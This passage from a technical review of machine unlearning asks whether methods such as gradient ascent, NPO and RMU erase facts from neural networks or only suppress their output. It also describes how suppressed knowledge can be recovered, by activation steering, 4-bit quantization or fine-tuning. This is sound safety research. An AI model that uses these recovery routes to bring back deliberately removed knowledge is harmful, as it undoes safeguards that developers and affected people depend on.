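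To test whether the late layers were necessary, the researchers then froze group 4 and the head and trained only the earlier layers, which hold 24.8% of the weights. Accuracy on the forgotten class still fell to between 0% and 4%, while accuracy on the other classes matched a retrained model's. The table also includes results from a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features with the labels of all classes, including the forgotten one.

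| Recovery of the forgotten class | Prototype test, CIFAR-10 | Prototype test, CIFAR-100 | Linear probe, CIFAR-10 | Linear probe, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SalUn's mask | 93.2% | 25.5% | 98.0% | 92.5% |
| Group 4 and head frozen | 92.1% | 59.0% | 96.8% | 92.2% |
| Retrained model | 41.5% | 25.4% | 91.8% | 87.4% |

The result rules out a strong version of the output-layer explanation, in which suppression comes first because the loss acts through the last layers. The last layers were frozen here, and the network still stopped predicting the class while keeping it separable from the others. The late layers may still make suppression faster. With them frozen, unlearning on CIFAR-100 took a median of two to three epochs, compared with one epoch for SalUn's mask, although freezing also left far fewer weights to train.

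In the retrained row, a network that had never seen the class still separated it 91.8% of the time on CIFAR-10, because features that distinguish the other nine classes also work for the tenth. Only the gap of about five points above this retrained model is therefore evidence that the unlearned networks kept something about the class. The gap is consistent across both datasets, but it is much smaller than a score of 97% alone would suggest.

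On CIFAR-100, unlearning came closer to removal by the prototype test when the late layers were free to change. The original model scored 67.9% on this test. Unlearning lowered the score to that of a retrained model with the late layers free, but only to 59.0% with them frozen. Habbati and colleagues do not count the lower score as removal, because the probe could still detect the class more easily than in a retrained model. Both tests use features that come directly out of group 4, so a change to group 4 can rearrange those features and lower the score on the cruder prototype test without making the class harder for a trained probe to detect.

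The activations also changed most in group 4, while those in groups 1 to 3 stayed very similar to the original network's. Even in group 4, unlearning changed them much less than retraining did. For the airplane class, similarity to the original was about 0.6 after unlearning with SalUn's mask and 0.21 after retraining, on a scale where 1 means that two networks arrange the same images in the same way.

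These results are for whole classes in a small convolutional network, and a fact in a language model is a much smaller target. The experiment still shows that late layers can have large gradients and large activation changes, and removal can be incomplete, without those layers causing the suppression.

### Comparing and restoring activations in language models

In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) compared activations before and after unlearning in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma2-9B. They translated TOFU's invented author biographies into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and fine-tuned a separate model on the biographies in each language. They then trained each model to prefer "I don't know" to the true answers for 1% of the authors. For Qwen, with fine-tuning and unlearning both in English, the score on questions about those authors fell from 93 to 3.

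At the last token of each question, the hidden states of the unlearned Qwen model stayed close to those of the fine-tuned model through the early and middle layers and diverged only in the later ones. The researchers conclude that unlearning mainly affects the stage where the model turns its internal representation into words.

Small changes could accumulate to produce the same curve. Cosine similarity is also insensitive here, since the researchers found high values even for pairs of unrelated questions. In other analyses, they found differences at earlier layers. When they projected the hidden states for Chinese questions onto the two directions of greatest variation, the fine-tuned and unlearned models were clearly separate by layer 10 of 28. The distance between the two models' average hidden states was roughly constant across layers.

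The unlearned model also did not return to the state of the base model, which had never seen any biographies. This is weaker evidence against removal than it seems, because a model retrained without the forgotten authors would still know the other 99% and would probably differ from the base model too.

A steering experiment gives much better evidence of suppression. The researchers took the fine-tuned model, made it unlearn a different group of authors, and recorded the average shift in its hidden states. They then subtracted that shift from the hidden states of the original unlearned model while it answered questions. This restored about 50% of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90% in Gemma. The shift contained nothing about the forgotten authors, so the facts about them must still have been in the weights. The percentages are upper limits, because the researchers chose the strength of the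 intervention using the forget set itself.

For Qwen in English, steering worked best in the middle and later layers. Intervening there can undo the suppression, but the weights that cause it could be in earlier layers.

Another result suggests that unlearning changes more than the layers that produce a particular language. A model that had learned the biographies in Turkish scored 99 on the forget questions in Turkish and only 11 in English, but unlearning the biographies in English lowered its Turkish score by 55 points. Unlearning must have changed something that both languages use, possibly a general tendency to decline questions about these authors. The steering result supports this, since a shift measured on English questions also restored some answers in the other languages.

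Earlier work had tried to locate the effect by putting parts of the original model back. Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, made Llama-2-7B-chat and OLMo-7B unlearn ten well-known concepts each, using gradient difference and a preference method. They then restored one kind of component at a time, in windows of five consecutive layers, and measured how far the logits returned to their original values. Their score is

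$$1 - \frac{\text{squared logit error after restoration}}{\text{squared logit error before restoration}}$$

so 1 means full recovery and 0 means none.

Restoring the output vectors of the feed-forward neurons gave scores below 0.001 at every depth. Restoring the neurons' activations in the last two or three layers gave 0.8 or more. Restoring the attention outputs in later layers gave more than 0.3 in one model and more than 0.4 in the other. Restoring activations and attention together gave more than 0.9.

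If training had mostly cancelled the facts by writing new vectors into unrelated neurons, restoring the output vectors should have helped recover those facts. The near-zero scores suggest that training mostly changed the neurons' activations and left the stored vectors intact. However, the test doesn't rule out a cancellation spread thinly over 30 layers, which could survive the restoration of any five.

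The high score for late activations is weaker evidence of where unlearning changed the network. A neuron's activation depends on what earlier layers computed, so copying the original model's activations into the last layers also copies in an answer that model had already produced. The score would be high even if unlearning had erased the fact from layer 10 and left the last layers unchanged.

Hong and colleagues set the unembedding matrix aside because its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.999. If they computed this over the whole matrix, they could have missed large changes to the rows for a few tokens. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, so replacing 30 rows of equal length with unrelated vectors would still leave a similarity above 0.999. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to this matrix might matter.

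### Scoring the knowledge that remains

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) defines a newer measure, the Unlearning Depth Score. It tests whether the original model can still recover a fact from another model's hidden states, and its calculation includes a retrained model.

In the first stage, the researchers run the original and the retrained model on the same question and answer. At the positions that predict the answer, they replace the original model's hidden state after layer $\ell$ with the retrained model's, then run the original model's remaining layers. The average fall in the log-probability of the answer tokens is $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$. A large fall means the original model's hidden state at that layer contains information about the answer that the retrained model lacks.

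The second stage repeats this with hidden states from the unlearned model, which gives $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. If the unlearned model has lost the fact at that layer, the two falls should be about equal. If it has kept the fact, the second should be near zero. The score averages the ratio over all layers where $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ exceeds 0.05, and gives more weight to layers where it is large:

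$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}} \cdot \text{clip}\left(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}} / \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\, 0,\, 1\right)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}$$

Here clip replaces ratios below 0 with 0 and ratios above 1 with 1. An untouched model scores 0 and a retrained one scores 1.

The answer to one TOFU question was "historical fiction". At layer 9, the retrained model's hidden state lowered the answer's log-probability by 0.346 and the unlearned model's by 0.039, so the fact was 11% erased. At the last layer, the figures were 1.713 and 0.436, or 25%. The overall score was 0.21. When the researchers instead decoded the hidden states directly with the original unembedding matrix, layers 7 to 13 appeared to have lost the fact completely. Unlearning had therefore changed the middle layers considerably in this case, but the original model's later layers could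 still decode the result.

The researchers applied the score to Llama-3.2-1B after eight unlearning methods, with 10% of the TOFU authors as the forget set. They chose each method's settings using a combined measure of forgetting, privacy and general usefulness, which did not include the new score.

| Method | Training signal on the forget set | Depth score |
|---|---|---|
| UNDIAL | imitate the original outputs with the correct token's logit lowered | 0.871 |
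| AltPO | prefer a plausible wrong answer to the true one | 0.816 |
| SimNPO | NPO without a reference model, adjusted for answer length | 0.739 |
| IdkDPO | prefer "I don't know" to the true answer | 0.686 |
| RMU | push hidden states towards a random target | 0.667 |
| NPO | lower the probability relative to the original model | 0.619 |
| Gradient difference | lower the probability directly | 0.515 |
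| IdkNLL | train on "I don't know" as the answer | 0.251 |
| Retrained model | none | 1 |

Lee and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.77 best separated models that had seen the forget set from models that had not. Only UNDIAL and AltPO scored above it. UNDIAL did very badly on a separate privacy test, which checks whether an attacker can tell that the model was once trained on the text. Scores also depend a good deal on the training settings. Raising the learning rate from $2\times10^{-5}$ to $5\times10^{-5}$ increased an NPO model's score by 0.199, which would put it above the threshold.

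Despite the score's name, a model can score high without deep changes. Later layers get more weight because $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ tends to grow with depth. In the example above, the last two of the five layers listed have 71% of the total weight. A model that blocked the answer completely in those two layers and left the other three intact would score about 0.71, more than NPO did. The score measures how much knowledge the original model can still read, but finding where the loss occurs requires the values for each layer.

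The procedure also gives the model the true answer up to the token it has to predict. A model that has learned to say "I don't know" may refuse at the start of an answer but continue correctly once it has the first half of the sentence. One IdkNLL model scored 0.624 on yes/no questions and below 0.05 on every other type. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because "I don't know" works as a negation of a yes/no answer and so changes deeper layers. A simpler possible explanation is that yes/no answers have no opening words to supply, so the model has to predict the answer at the point where it learned to refuse.

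Still, the depth score tracks knowledge much better than activation similarity or gradients do. The researchers tested several measures on 30 models trained with the forget set and 30 trained without it, and they report how often each measure would correctly rank a random pair with one model from each group. Guessing would give 0.5. The depth score reached 0.971 and direct decoding 0.927, compared with 0.712 for a measure based on squared gradients and 0.648 for one based on activation similarity. These figures suggest that a plot of activation changes by layer is a poor guide to where a model has lost knowledge.

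### Late targets and shallow gradients

*Less is More* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes Geometric Unlearning, which trains the hidden states around a person's name to resemble those the model produces when it refuses or expresses uncertainty. The paper compares the effects of applying the unlearning loss at different layers of Llama-3.2-1B. Extraction strength is the share of an answer that the model can complete word for word, so lower values are better for unlearning.

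| Target layers | Extraction strength | General usefulness | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.498 | 0.588 | 40 |
| First five | 0.502 | 0.591 | 40 |
| Middle | 0.487 | 0.591 | 40 |
| Last | 0.182 | 0.579 | 22 |
| Last two | 0.172 | 0.577 | 27 |
| Last five | 0.165 | 0.568 | 35 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the last one or two layers give the best trade-off. This supports the idea that changing the end of the network is the quickest way to suppress outputs. But the comparison includes no retrained model or recovery attack, and they do not claim that the method erases knowledge completely.

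This result differs from the ResNet experiment, in which early layers alone could suppress the output, because the two methods use different losses. Habbati and colleagues trained on the output labels, so the early layers could change in any way that produced the wrong label. Geometric Unlearning instead specifies a target for the hidden state, and a refusal-like state in layer 1 does not force the remaining layers to produce a refusal. The "target layer" is also the layer whose hidden state the loss is computed on, so a loss on the last layer can change the weights of every layer below it unless those are frozen.

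Wang and colleagues report the clearest opposing result, concluding that unlearning affects shallow layers more than deep ones. They base this on $e$, the dot product of the unlearning gradient and the ordinary gradient. A small plain gradient step of size $\eta$ on the unlearning loss changes the ordinary loss by about $-\eta e$. A negative $e$ therefore means that the step makes the model worse at predicting the text, which is the aim on the forget set but collateral damage on other text. Because a dot product is a sum over weights, $e$ can be split by layer. For GA on the forget set, each layer's part reflects only the size of that layer's gradient.

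In Llama-2-7B, the first third of the layers had much larger values than the middle and last thirds, under both GA and NPO. The unembedding matrix's values were negligible under NPO but large under GA, where they did not return to near zero late in training. The researchers attribute this to continued scaling of the matrix's weights, which keeps lowering GA's unbounded loss. If steepness decides which solution comes first, these results count against a version of premise 2 that ties steepness to the output end of the network.

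Wang and colleagues trained with AdamW by default, so the results do not show that shallow weights moved further. They also clipped gradients to a maximum norm of 1, so the surge in the GA run did not produce equally large steps. The surge came when the model was already well into unlearning, so it is weak evidence about which route the model took first.

These results are consistent with the multilingual study. A large gradient in an early layer means that a small change there has a large effect on the output, so early activations can stay almost the same while late ones change a lot, as in the example with the weights $b$ and $c$. The restoration results of Hong and colleagues are also consistent with the multilingual study, because restoring the original activations in the last layers would undo the effect of changes made anywhere below them.

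The ResNet study measures the same quantity and seems to find the opposite, but much of the difference comes from how the two networks distribute their weights. Llama's layers are all the same size, so its thirds are roughly comparable, whereas a ResNet-18 has most of its weights near the end. Per weight, the forget gradient in the ResNet was larger in the earliest layers on both datasets. The one exception is the random-label loss on CIFAR-10, where the gradient is still clearly larger in the late layers.

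The interpretations still conflict. Wang and colleagues infer that unlearning distorts general knowledge in shallow layers, while Xiang and colleagues infer that it leaves those layers mostly intact. Weight change is the least studied of the four quantities and the one that could decide between these interpretations. One could restore the original weights of only the shallow layers, then of only the deep layers, and see which set brings the facts back. Hong and colleagues did this only for output vectors.

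Where unlearning changes the network may also vary from case to case. In *Behemoth*, Iofinova and Alistarh (2026) trained a 31-million-parameter model entirely on synthetic facts and then edited some of them. The best layers to edit depended on the editing method and the size of the change, and copying activations between runs was of limited use for choosing them.

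## How small a change is enough, and the bias toward nearby solutions

Few studies have measured how far unlearning moves the weights of each layer, but one can calculate how far they need to move. This distance matters for premises 2 and 3, that output-blocking solutions lie near the original model and that gradient descent reaches nearby solutions first. If a tiny change satisfies the forget loss and training stops there, most of the stored knowledge may survive because training barely changed the weights.

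### The smallest change that lowers one logit

Suppose that only the correct token's row $w_y$ of the unembedding matrix may move. The token's logit is $z_y = w_y \cdot h$, so lowering it by $m$ requires a change with $\Delta w \cdot h = -m$. Any part of $\Delta w$ at right angles to $h$ adds length without affecting the logit. The shortest change therefore points directly against $h$:

$$\Delta w = -\frac{m}{\|h\|^2}\,h, \qquad \|\Delta w\| = \frac{m}{\|h\|}$$

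If $m = 10$ and the hidden state has a norm of 50, the row needs to move by 0.2. This divides the token's odds by about 22,000, which takes a probability of 0.99 to below 0.005. If the row has length 1, it changes by only 20%.

If all the layers may move, let $g$ be the gradient of the logit with respect to every weight in the model. For small changes the logit falls by about $-g\cdot\Delta\theta$, and the same argument gives a smallest change of $m/\|g\|$. The hidden state is one part of $g$, so

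$$\|g\|^2 = \|h\|^2 + \|g_{\text{earlier}}\|^2$$

and the smallest change to the whole model is never larger than the smallest change to the row alone. Suppose the gradient for the earlier layers has a norm of 120. Then $\|g\| = 130$ and the smallest change is 0.077. The row supplies only 1.5 of the 10 units by which the logit falls, and the earlier layers supply the other 8.5. With an earlier gradient of 10 instead of 120, the row would supply 9.6. The shortest route therefore runs through the output end of the network only if the gradients are largest there.

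In this linear approximation, the nearest solution always lies along the steepest direction, so the two claims in premise 2 are equivalent. In the first invented example, blocking had a slope of 3 and erosion of the fact had a slope of 1. Gradient descent stopped at $b = 3$, $r = 1$, a distance of 3.16 from the start, and no closer point lowers the logit by 10. Blocking alone would require a distance of 3.33, and erosion alone would require 10.

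The approximation fails once the gradient changes along the way. *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning* (Oymak and Soltanolkotabi, 2018) proves a lower bound on the distance that allows for this. For one logit, every solution is at least $m/\beta$ away, where $\beta$ is the largest gradient norm in the region. If the gradient norm in the example could grow from 130 to 260, a solution might be as close as 0.038, but no closer.

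Protecting other text makes the change larger. To keep the retain set's logits unchanged, at least for small changes, the update must be orthogonal to their gradients. Only the part of the forget gradient that is also orthogonal to them, $g_\perp$, is then useful, so the smallest change is $m/\|g_\perp\|$. If 99% of the squared length of the hidden state in the first example lies in the span of the retain gradients, $g_\perp$ has a norm of 5, and the row has to move by 2.0, twice its own length, instead of 0.2.

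### Many forget examples at once

Now suppose there are $N$ forget examples, each with a gradient of norm $G$ and a logit that must fall by $m$. If the gradients are orthogonal, each example needs its own change of length $m/G$, and the changes add up by Pythagoras to $\sqrt N\, m/G$. If the gradients are identical, one change of length $m/G$ serves all of them. Between these extremes, when every pair of gradients has the same cosine similarity $c$, the smallest change is

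$$\frac{m}{G}\sqrt{\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\,c}}$$

For 100 examples, the weight change needed is 10 times as large as for one example when the similarity between their gradients is $c = 0$, about 3 times as large at $c = 0.1$, and 1.4 times as large at $c = 0.5$. Even a slight similarity limits how large the change must be, however many examples there are. At $c = 0.1$, a million examples need a change only 3.2 times as large as one example does.

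This affects which kind of blocking requires only a small change. Facts with different answers use different rows of the unembedding matrix, so their gradients for those rows are orthogonal regardless of the hidden states. Suppressing 100 such answers row by row would take a total change of 2.0 in the example above. Erasing 100 separately stored facts would also take a change ten times as large as erasing one. A change that acts on something the forget examples share, such as the tendency to answer questions about a particular group of authors, could be little larger for 100 facts than for one. The advantage of shared blocking therefore grows with the forget set, as it did in the two-weight model when many facts shared one output weight.

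### Unlearning with a single bias term

Image classifiers are the limiting case. Their last layer usually adds a bias term $b_c$ to the logit of each class $c$. The gradient of the logit with respect to that term is 1 for every image, so lowering the bias by 15 lowers the class's logit by 15 on every image in the class.

In *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) subtracted a constant from the bias of one class in trained ResNet-18 classifiers and changed nothing else.

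| Dataset | Amount subtracted | Accuracy on the forgotten class | Accuracy on the other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 15 | 93.2% → 0% | 95.5% → 96.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 25 | 76.0% → 0% | 76.5% → 76.6% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 10 | 52.0% → 0% | 65.2% → 65.3% |

Accuracy on the other classes rises slightly because the model no longer misclassifies their images as the forgotten class. The edit passes the standard tests of forgetting, retained accuracy and speed, although adding the constant back would restore the original model exactly.

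Changing a single number can still be a large change. The gradient for the class's row of weights is the bias gradient multiplied by the image's features. If the feature vector has a norm of 10, lowering that image's logit by 15 takes a movement of only 1.5 in the row, but 15 in the bias. Plain gradient descent would therefore move the row much more than the bias. It is biased toward short movements, regardless of how many weights change.

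A low bias also does not prove suppression. When a class is missing from the training data, the gradient of the ordinary training loss with respect to its bias is the class's predicted probability. This is always positive, so training keeps lowering the bias. Zheng and colleagues found unusually low biases for forgotten classes both after fine-tuning on the remaining classes and after retraining from scratch. They propose two methods that avoid such extreme biases and spread the change over more of the last layer, but both freeze the earlier layers, which compute the features.

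The shortcut works because no retained image has the forgotten label. In a language model, however, the tokens that express a forgotten fact usually appear in retain text too. Lowering the logit of "Paris" on every input would hide the capital of France, but it would also make the model worse at predicting all other text about Paris. Blocking only that fact requires a change that depends on the context, and the damage then depends on how much that context overlaps with retain text.

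### Why quantization can bring the text back

An experiment with quantization, which rounds each weight to the nearest point on a grid to save memory, seemed to show that unlearning moves the weights of language models too little. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained models to unlearn BBC news articles and the Harry Potter novels, the two forget sets of the MUSE benchmark, and then rounded the weights to 4 bits. Among methods that also protected the model's general usefulness, the models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge before rounding and 83% after it.

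One of these models was trained to forget the novels using GA and a penalty for changing its outputs on retain text. The researchers gave it the openings of passages and scored how closely its continuations matched the books.

| Model | Full precision | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 |
| Unlearned | 13.0 | 12.4 | 75.6 |
| Retrained | 14.3 | not reported | 13.6 |

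Rounding adds no information about the books, so the unlearned model's weights must still have contained the text. Models trained with GA alone scored zero before and after rounding, but they also scored zero on questions about the retain set.

Zhang and colleagues explain the reversal by the size of the grid. The distance between neighbouring grid points is

$$\Delta = \frac{\max|w|}{2^{\text{bits}-1}}$$

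If the largest weight in a group is 200, the quantization step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Unlearning typically uses learning rates of $10^{-5}$ or less, compared with $10^{-4}$ or more for ordinary training, and a retain loss limits the changes further. Most weights therefore round to the same value before and after unlearning. *Quantization-Robust LLM Unlearning via Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) gives the same explanation and proposes restricting the update to low-rank matrices as a remedy.

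Small weight changes are probably only part of the reason rounding can undo unlearning. If 100 weights are spread evenly across one rounding step of length 1 and each is lowered by 0.01, 99 of them round to the same value as before and one rounds to a value a full step lower. The sum of the rounded weights therefore still falls by 1, and if all 100 weights affect a logit equally, rounding preserves the entire drop in that logit. Rounding also increases the distance between the original and lowered weights from 0.1 to 1. In a linear model with billions of such weights, random differences would largely average out and the unlearning would survive.

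Something nonlinear must therefore also happen. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) traces the failure to sharp directions specific to the forget set, along which small disturbances undo the forgetting. On this account, forgetting depends on a delicate combination of weights, which rounding noise disrupts. Under both explanations, 4-bit rounding should do more harm than 8-bit rounding.

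Both also predict that larger updates survive rounding better, and they did. Zhang and colleagues raised the learning rate to between $5\times10^{-5}$ and $2\times10^{-4}$ and updated only the parts of the network with the largest forget gradients. With GA and the same penalty, the score for reproducing the novels was 16.6 before 4-bit rounding and 16.4 after. However, with a different retain loss, the larger updates lowered the model's score on a test of factual knowledge from 6.7 to zero.

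The effect of quantization varies a good deal between methods. In *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), 4-bit rounding raised one MUSE forget score from 0 to 71 for SimNPO, a variant of NPO, but lowered all four forget scores for RMU. Fine-tuning on other facts brings back much of what RMU hides, so passing a quantization test is only weak evidence that knowledge was removed, though failing one is much stronger evidence that it remains.

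### When gradient descent reaches the nearest solution

Training does not necessarily find a nearby solution just because one exists. The clearest theorem about when it does concerns linear least squares with more parameters than examples, where infinitely many parameter settings fit the data exactly. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues, 2018) explains why gradient descent reaches the one closest to its start. Each example's gradient is a multiple of its input vector, so the parameters can move only within the space that the inputs span. Exactly one solution can be reached from the start this way. Reaching any other would also require moving at right angles to that space, so every other solution is farther from the start.

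As long as training converges, this result holds for any step size and any order of the examples, but it depends on the Euclidean norm. Steepest descent in another norm does not always find the closest solution in that norm. In a counterexample from Gunasekar and colleagues with three parameters and two data points, the solution changed with the step size, and even infinitely small steps did not lead to the closest one. This matters for Adam because it resembles steepest descent under the largest-entry norm. With one forget example, sign descent does find the closest solution in that norm, which is $b = r = 2.5$ in the invented example, but this is not guaranteed with several examples.

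Oymak and Soltanolkotabi extend the result to nonlinear least squares. Their theorem places two conditions on the Jacobian, the matrix whose rows are the gradients of the model's outputs on each example. In a large enough region around the starting point, its singular values must stay between two positive numbers $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and it must not change too much. Gradient descent with small enough steps then fits the data exactly and ends no further from the starting point than $4\beta/\alpha$ times the distance from there to the closest solution. Even smaller steps reduce the factor to $\beta/\alpha$.

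This guarantee is too loose to distinguish suppression from removal. In the invented example, removal alone is 3.16 times as far away as the nearest solution, which is within the factor of 4 that the theorem allows even when $\alpha = \beta$. The guarantee is weakest when forget examples have nearly identical gradients, which is also when shared blocking requires the smallest change. In that case, $\alpha$ is close to zero and the theorem allows a very large distance.

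The nearness theorem also does not predict where an unlearning run will stop, because of the losses used. Least squares has a finite target, but cross-entropy, the usual training loss of language models, keeps falling as the correct logit grows. According to Gunasekar and colleagues, when a linear classifier is trained with this type of loss on perfectly separable data, its weights grow without limit and their direction approaches that of the separator with the largest margin, regardless of where training started. An unlearning run is far too short to reach this limit, so the original model still affects where it stops.

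The GA loss has no minimum, so there is no nearest solution. Counting a model as a solution once its forget-set probability is low enough would require choosing a threshold, because the GA loss doesn't contain one. The NPO loss has a lower bound, but approaches it only as the probability goes to zero. RMU's forget term fits the theorem best because it is a squared error with a finite target, although the network is still nonlinear.

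The argument fails for models with depth, even the two-weight model $f = ab$, because gradient flow need not end at the nearest solution. From $a = 1$, $b = 4$, it ends at $a = 0$, $b = 3.87$, which is almost exactly the nearest point where $f = 0$. From $a = b = 2$, it approaches $a = b = 0$, a distance of 2.83, although setting either weight alone to zero would take a distance of only 2. In this second case, gradient flow erases the fact as well as blocking its output, even though blocking alone would be a smaller change.

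### The smallest change and the smallest model

People often describe gradient descent as preferring simple or small-norm solutions. For linear least squares, this follows from the nearness theorem if training starts at zero, because the solution nearest to zero is also the one with the smallest norm. Unlearning starts from a trained model, and the solution nearest to that model can be very different from the one with the smallest norm.

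Suppose a linear model has two weights. The retain set has one example, with input (1, 0) and target 2, and the forget set has one example, with input (1, 1) and target 7. Training on both gives the weights (2, 5). Training on the retain example alone, starting from zero, gives (2, 0). But (2, 5) already fits the retain example, so the smallest change to those weights that fits the retain data is zero.

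*Machine Unlearning under Overparameterization* (Block, Mokhtari and Shakkottai, 2025) therefore defines the goal of unlearning as the least complex model that fits the retain set, where complexity can be measured by the norm of the weights, for example. In the example above, that is the retrained model, (2, 0). It still outputs 2 on the forget input because it learned part of the answer from the retain example. Lowering that output as far as possible would move the model past the right solution.

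They also prove that loss gradients contain no information about the goal when the original model fits every example exactly. If an exact fit minimises each example's loss, then every gradient is zero at the original weights. Ascent on the forget set, descent on the retain set and any weighted combination of the two therefore leave the weights unchanged, apart from any random noise the method adds. With a squared loss, for example, the model at (2, 5) has zero error on both examples, so both gradients are zero.

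Language model training approaches this limit but does not reach it. Gradients on memorised text are small but not zero, and language models do not fit most of their training text exactly. The theorem therefore does not show that loss gradients are useless in practice.

Block and colleagues shrink the weights while keeping the change at right angles to the gradients of the model's outputs on the retain set. In the example, only the second weight can shrink without affecting the retain output, so the method moves directly from (2, 5) to (2, 0). They prove that the method is exact for linear models. It uses no forget data and removes whatever the retain outputs do not depend on. A language model's retain set is a small sample of what the model should keep, so the same method could erase much of the rest.

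They tested a practical version on a small network that had learned a sine curve along with some false points and then had to forget the false points. The table gives the median, over 20 trials, of the largest distance between the network's output and the true curve.

| Method | 10 epochs | 100 epochs | 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GA on the forget set | 3.56 | 27.7 | 1,700 |
| Descent on the retain set | 3.38 | 1.85 | 1.58 |
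| Shrinking with protected outputs | 1.89 | 1.07 | 0.84 |

Descent on the retain set had difficulty moving away from the original solution, which is consistent with the nearness argument. Gradient ascent moved far in the wrong direction, so its gradients were not zero in this network.

Another of their results distinguishes changing a network's outputs from removing what it stores. For a network with one hidden layer, they measure complexity by the number of active neurons. Their solution sets the output weights of surplus neurons to zero and leaves the first layer unchanged, so the features learned from the forget data remain. A second step then deletes the surplus neurons' input weights without changing the network's outputs. Even then, the remaining neurons keep input weights they learned from the full dataset.

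### When gradient ascent removes an example

Nothing so far rules out that GA can remove data. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2025), in *Provable Unlearning with Gradient Ascent on Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, prove that under certain conditions a single step is enough. The idea is easiest to see in a linear classifier. After long training, its weights are close to a sum with one term per example:

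$$w \approx \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is the input, $y_i$ is its label of 1 or −1, and $\lambda_i$ is the strength of the example's contribution. A GA step on one example subtracts a multiple of $y_i x_i$. A step of exactly the right size cancels that example's term and leaves the others in place.

Suppose the inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both with label 1, and the trained weights are (1, 1). Removing the second example's term gives (1, 0), the direction that training on the first example alone would produce. The model's output on the forgotten example is now 0, so it favors neither label. A step twice as large would give (1, −1), and the model would confidently predict the wrong label for the forgotten example. Nothing in the remaining data would lead a retrained model to do this.

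For two-layer networks, the theorem makes several assumptions:

- The labels are binary, and training has come close to a stationary point of the problem of maximising the margin.
- The inputs have similar lengths and are almost orthogonal to one another.
- The output weights stay fixed at their random starting values, and only the first layer learns.
- The step size matches the contribution of the example to be forgotten.

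The second condition is very strict. For 10 examples and 100 neurons, the inner product of any two inputs may be at most 0.0000025. Random vectors of length 1 in 1,000 dimensions typically have inner products of around 0.03. In the researchers' experiment with 10 points in 1,000 dimensions, the approximation got worse as the step size moved away from the value in the theorem.

Their measure of success is also weaker than matching a retrained model. It requires the unlearned network to be close to some approximate stationary point for the retain set, which is true of a retrained network but may also be true of many others. For linear classifiers, the solution is unique, and they prove that the unlearned weights point in nearly the same direction as the retrained ones.

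The proof shows that a gradient on the forget loss can point towards removal. It is weaker evidence about whether blocking would come first if both were possible, because the output weights are fixed, which rules out the simplest form of blocking. The proof also covers only one step of a carefully chosen size, whereas unlearning in a language model takes many steps towards a very low probability.

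### Correlation as a rival explanation

In *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025), Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues instead blame the statistical dependence between forget and retain data. If the model learns similar things from both sets, undoing the effect of one also undoes the effect of the other.

The simplest case is a forget set chosen at random. A retrained model has never seen these examples, so it should do about as well on them as on test data. With 1,000 random examples, the chance that its accuracies on the two sets differ by five percentage points or more is at most 1.3%. If a model has a test accuracy of 90%, driving its forget accuracy to zero therefore moves it away from the retrained model. The argument is weaker for facts nobody could guess, such as random birthdays, because a retrained model would score badly on those too.

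They also analyse logistic regression with gradient descent on the retain set and ascent on the forget set. Suppose 90 retain examples and 10 forget examples are all identical. With an exponential loss and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared weight, training on all 100 gives a weight of 1.75. Retraining on the 90 gives the same weight, so correct unlearning would change nothing. But their combined loss subtracts the average loss on the forget set from the average loss on the retain set, and the two cancel because the examples are identical. Only the penalty remains, and it drives the weight to zero. The weight moves away from the retrained value from the first step, so stopping early does not help.

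Much of the damage in this example comes from the weighting, since each forget example counts nine times as much as each retain example. If every example counted equally, the weight would fall only to about 1.67, which is still the wrong direction but a much smaller error. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues acknowledge that a different weighting can fix a particular case, but argue that any fixed weighting has a similar counterexample.

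Their experiments used ResNet-9 classifiers on CIFAR-10 and compared the predictions of 100 unlearned models with those of 100 retrained ones. In most runs, gradient ascent, with or without descent on the retain set, either hardly changed the model or broke it. The hardest forget sets contained images that strongly influenced the model's predictions. With only 10 random images to forget, some gradient ascent runs came close to retraining, but finding them required knowing the right learning rate and when to stop. This fits the proof by Melamed and colleagues, where success also depends on nearly independent examples and the right step size.

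Correlation and nearness predict different failures. Correlation explains why unlearning damages a model or moves it away from the retrained one, but not why a model that still works well would suppress a fact and keep it in its weights. Dependence between the facts also cannot explain the recovery that Deeb and Roger found, because none of their facts helped to predict another. Forget and retain questions may still share wording and format, which would make both blocking and removal harder, since either change has to avoid the directions the model uses for retain text.

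## Low-rank updates along directions the forget examples share

A change that acts on something all the forget examples share can suppress a hundred facts at little more cost than one. If gradient descent favours such changes, unlearning should act mainly along a few shared directions. Researchers often describe this as a low-rank update, but the phrase can refer to three different matrices:

- The gradient matrix is the gradient of the loss for one weight matrix at one training step. Its rank, the number of independent directions it acts on, is at most the number of tokens in the batch.
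- The weight change is the difference between the unlearned and the original weights. It adds up many gradients, after the optimizer has reshaped each one.
- The activation change has one row per token, which holds the difference between that token's activations in the two models.

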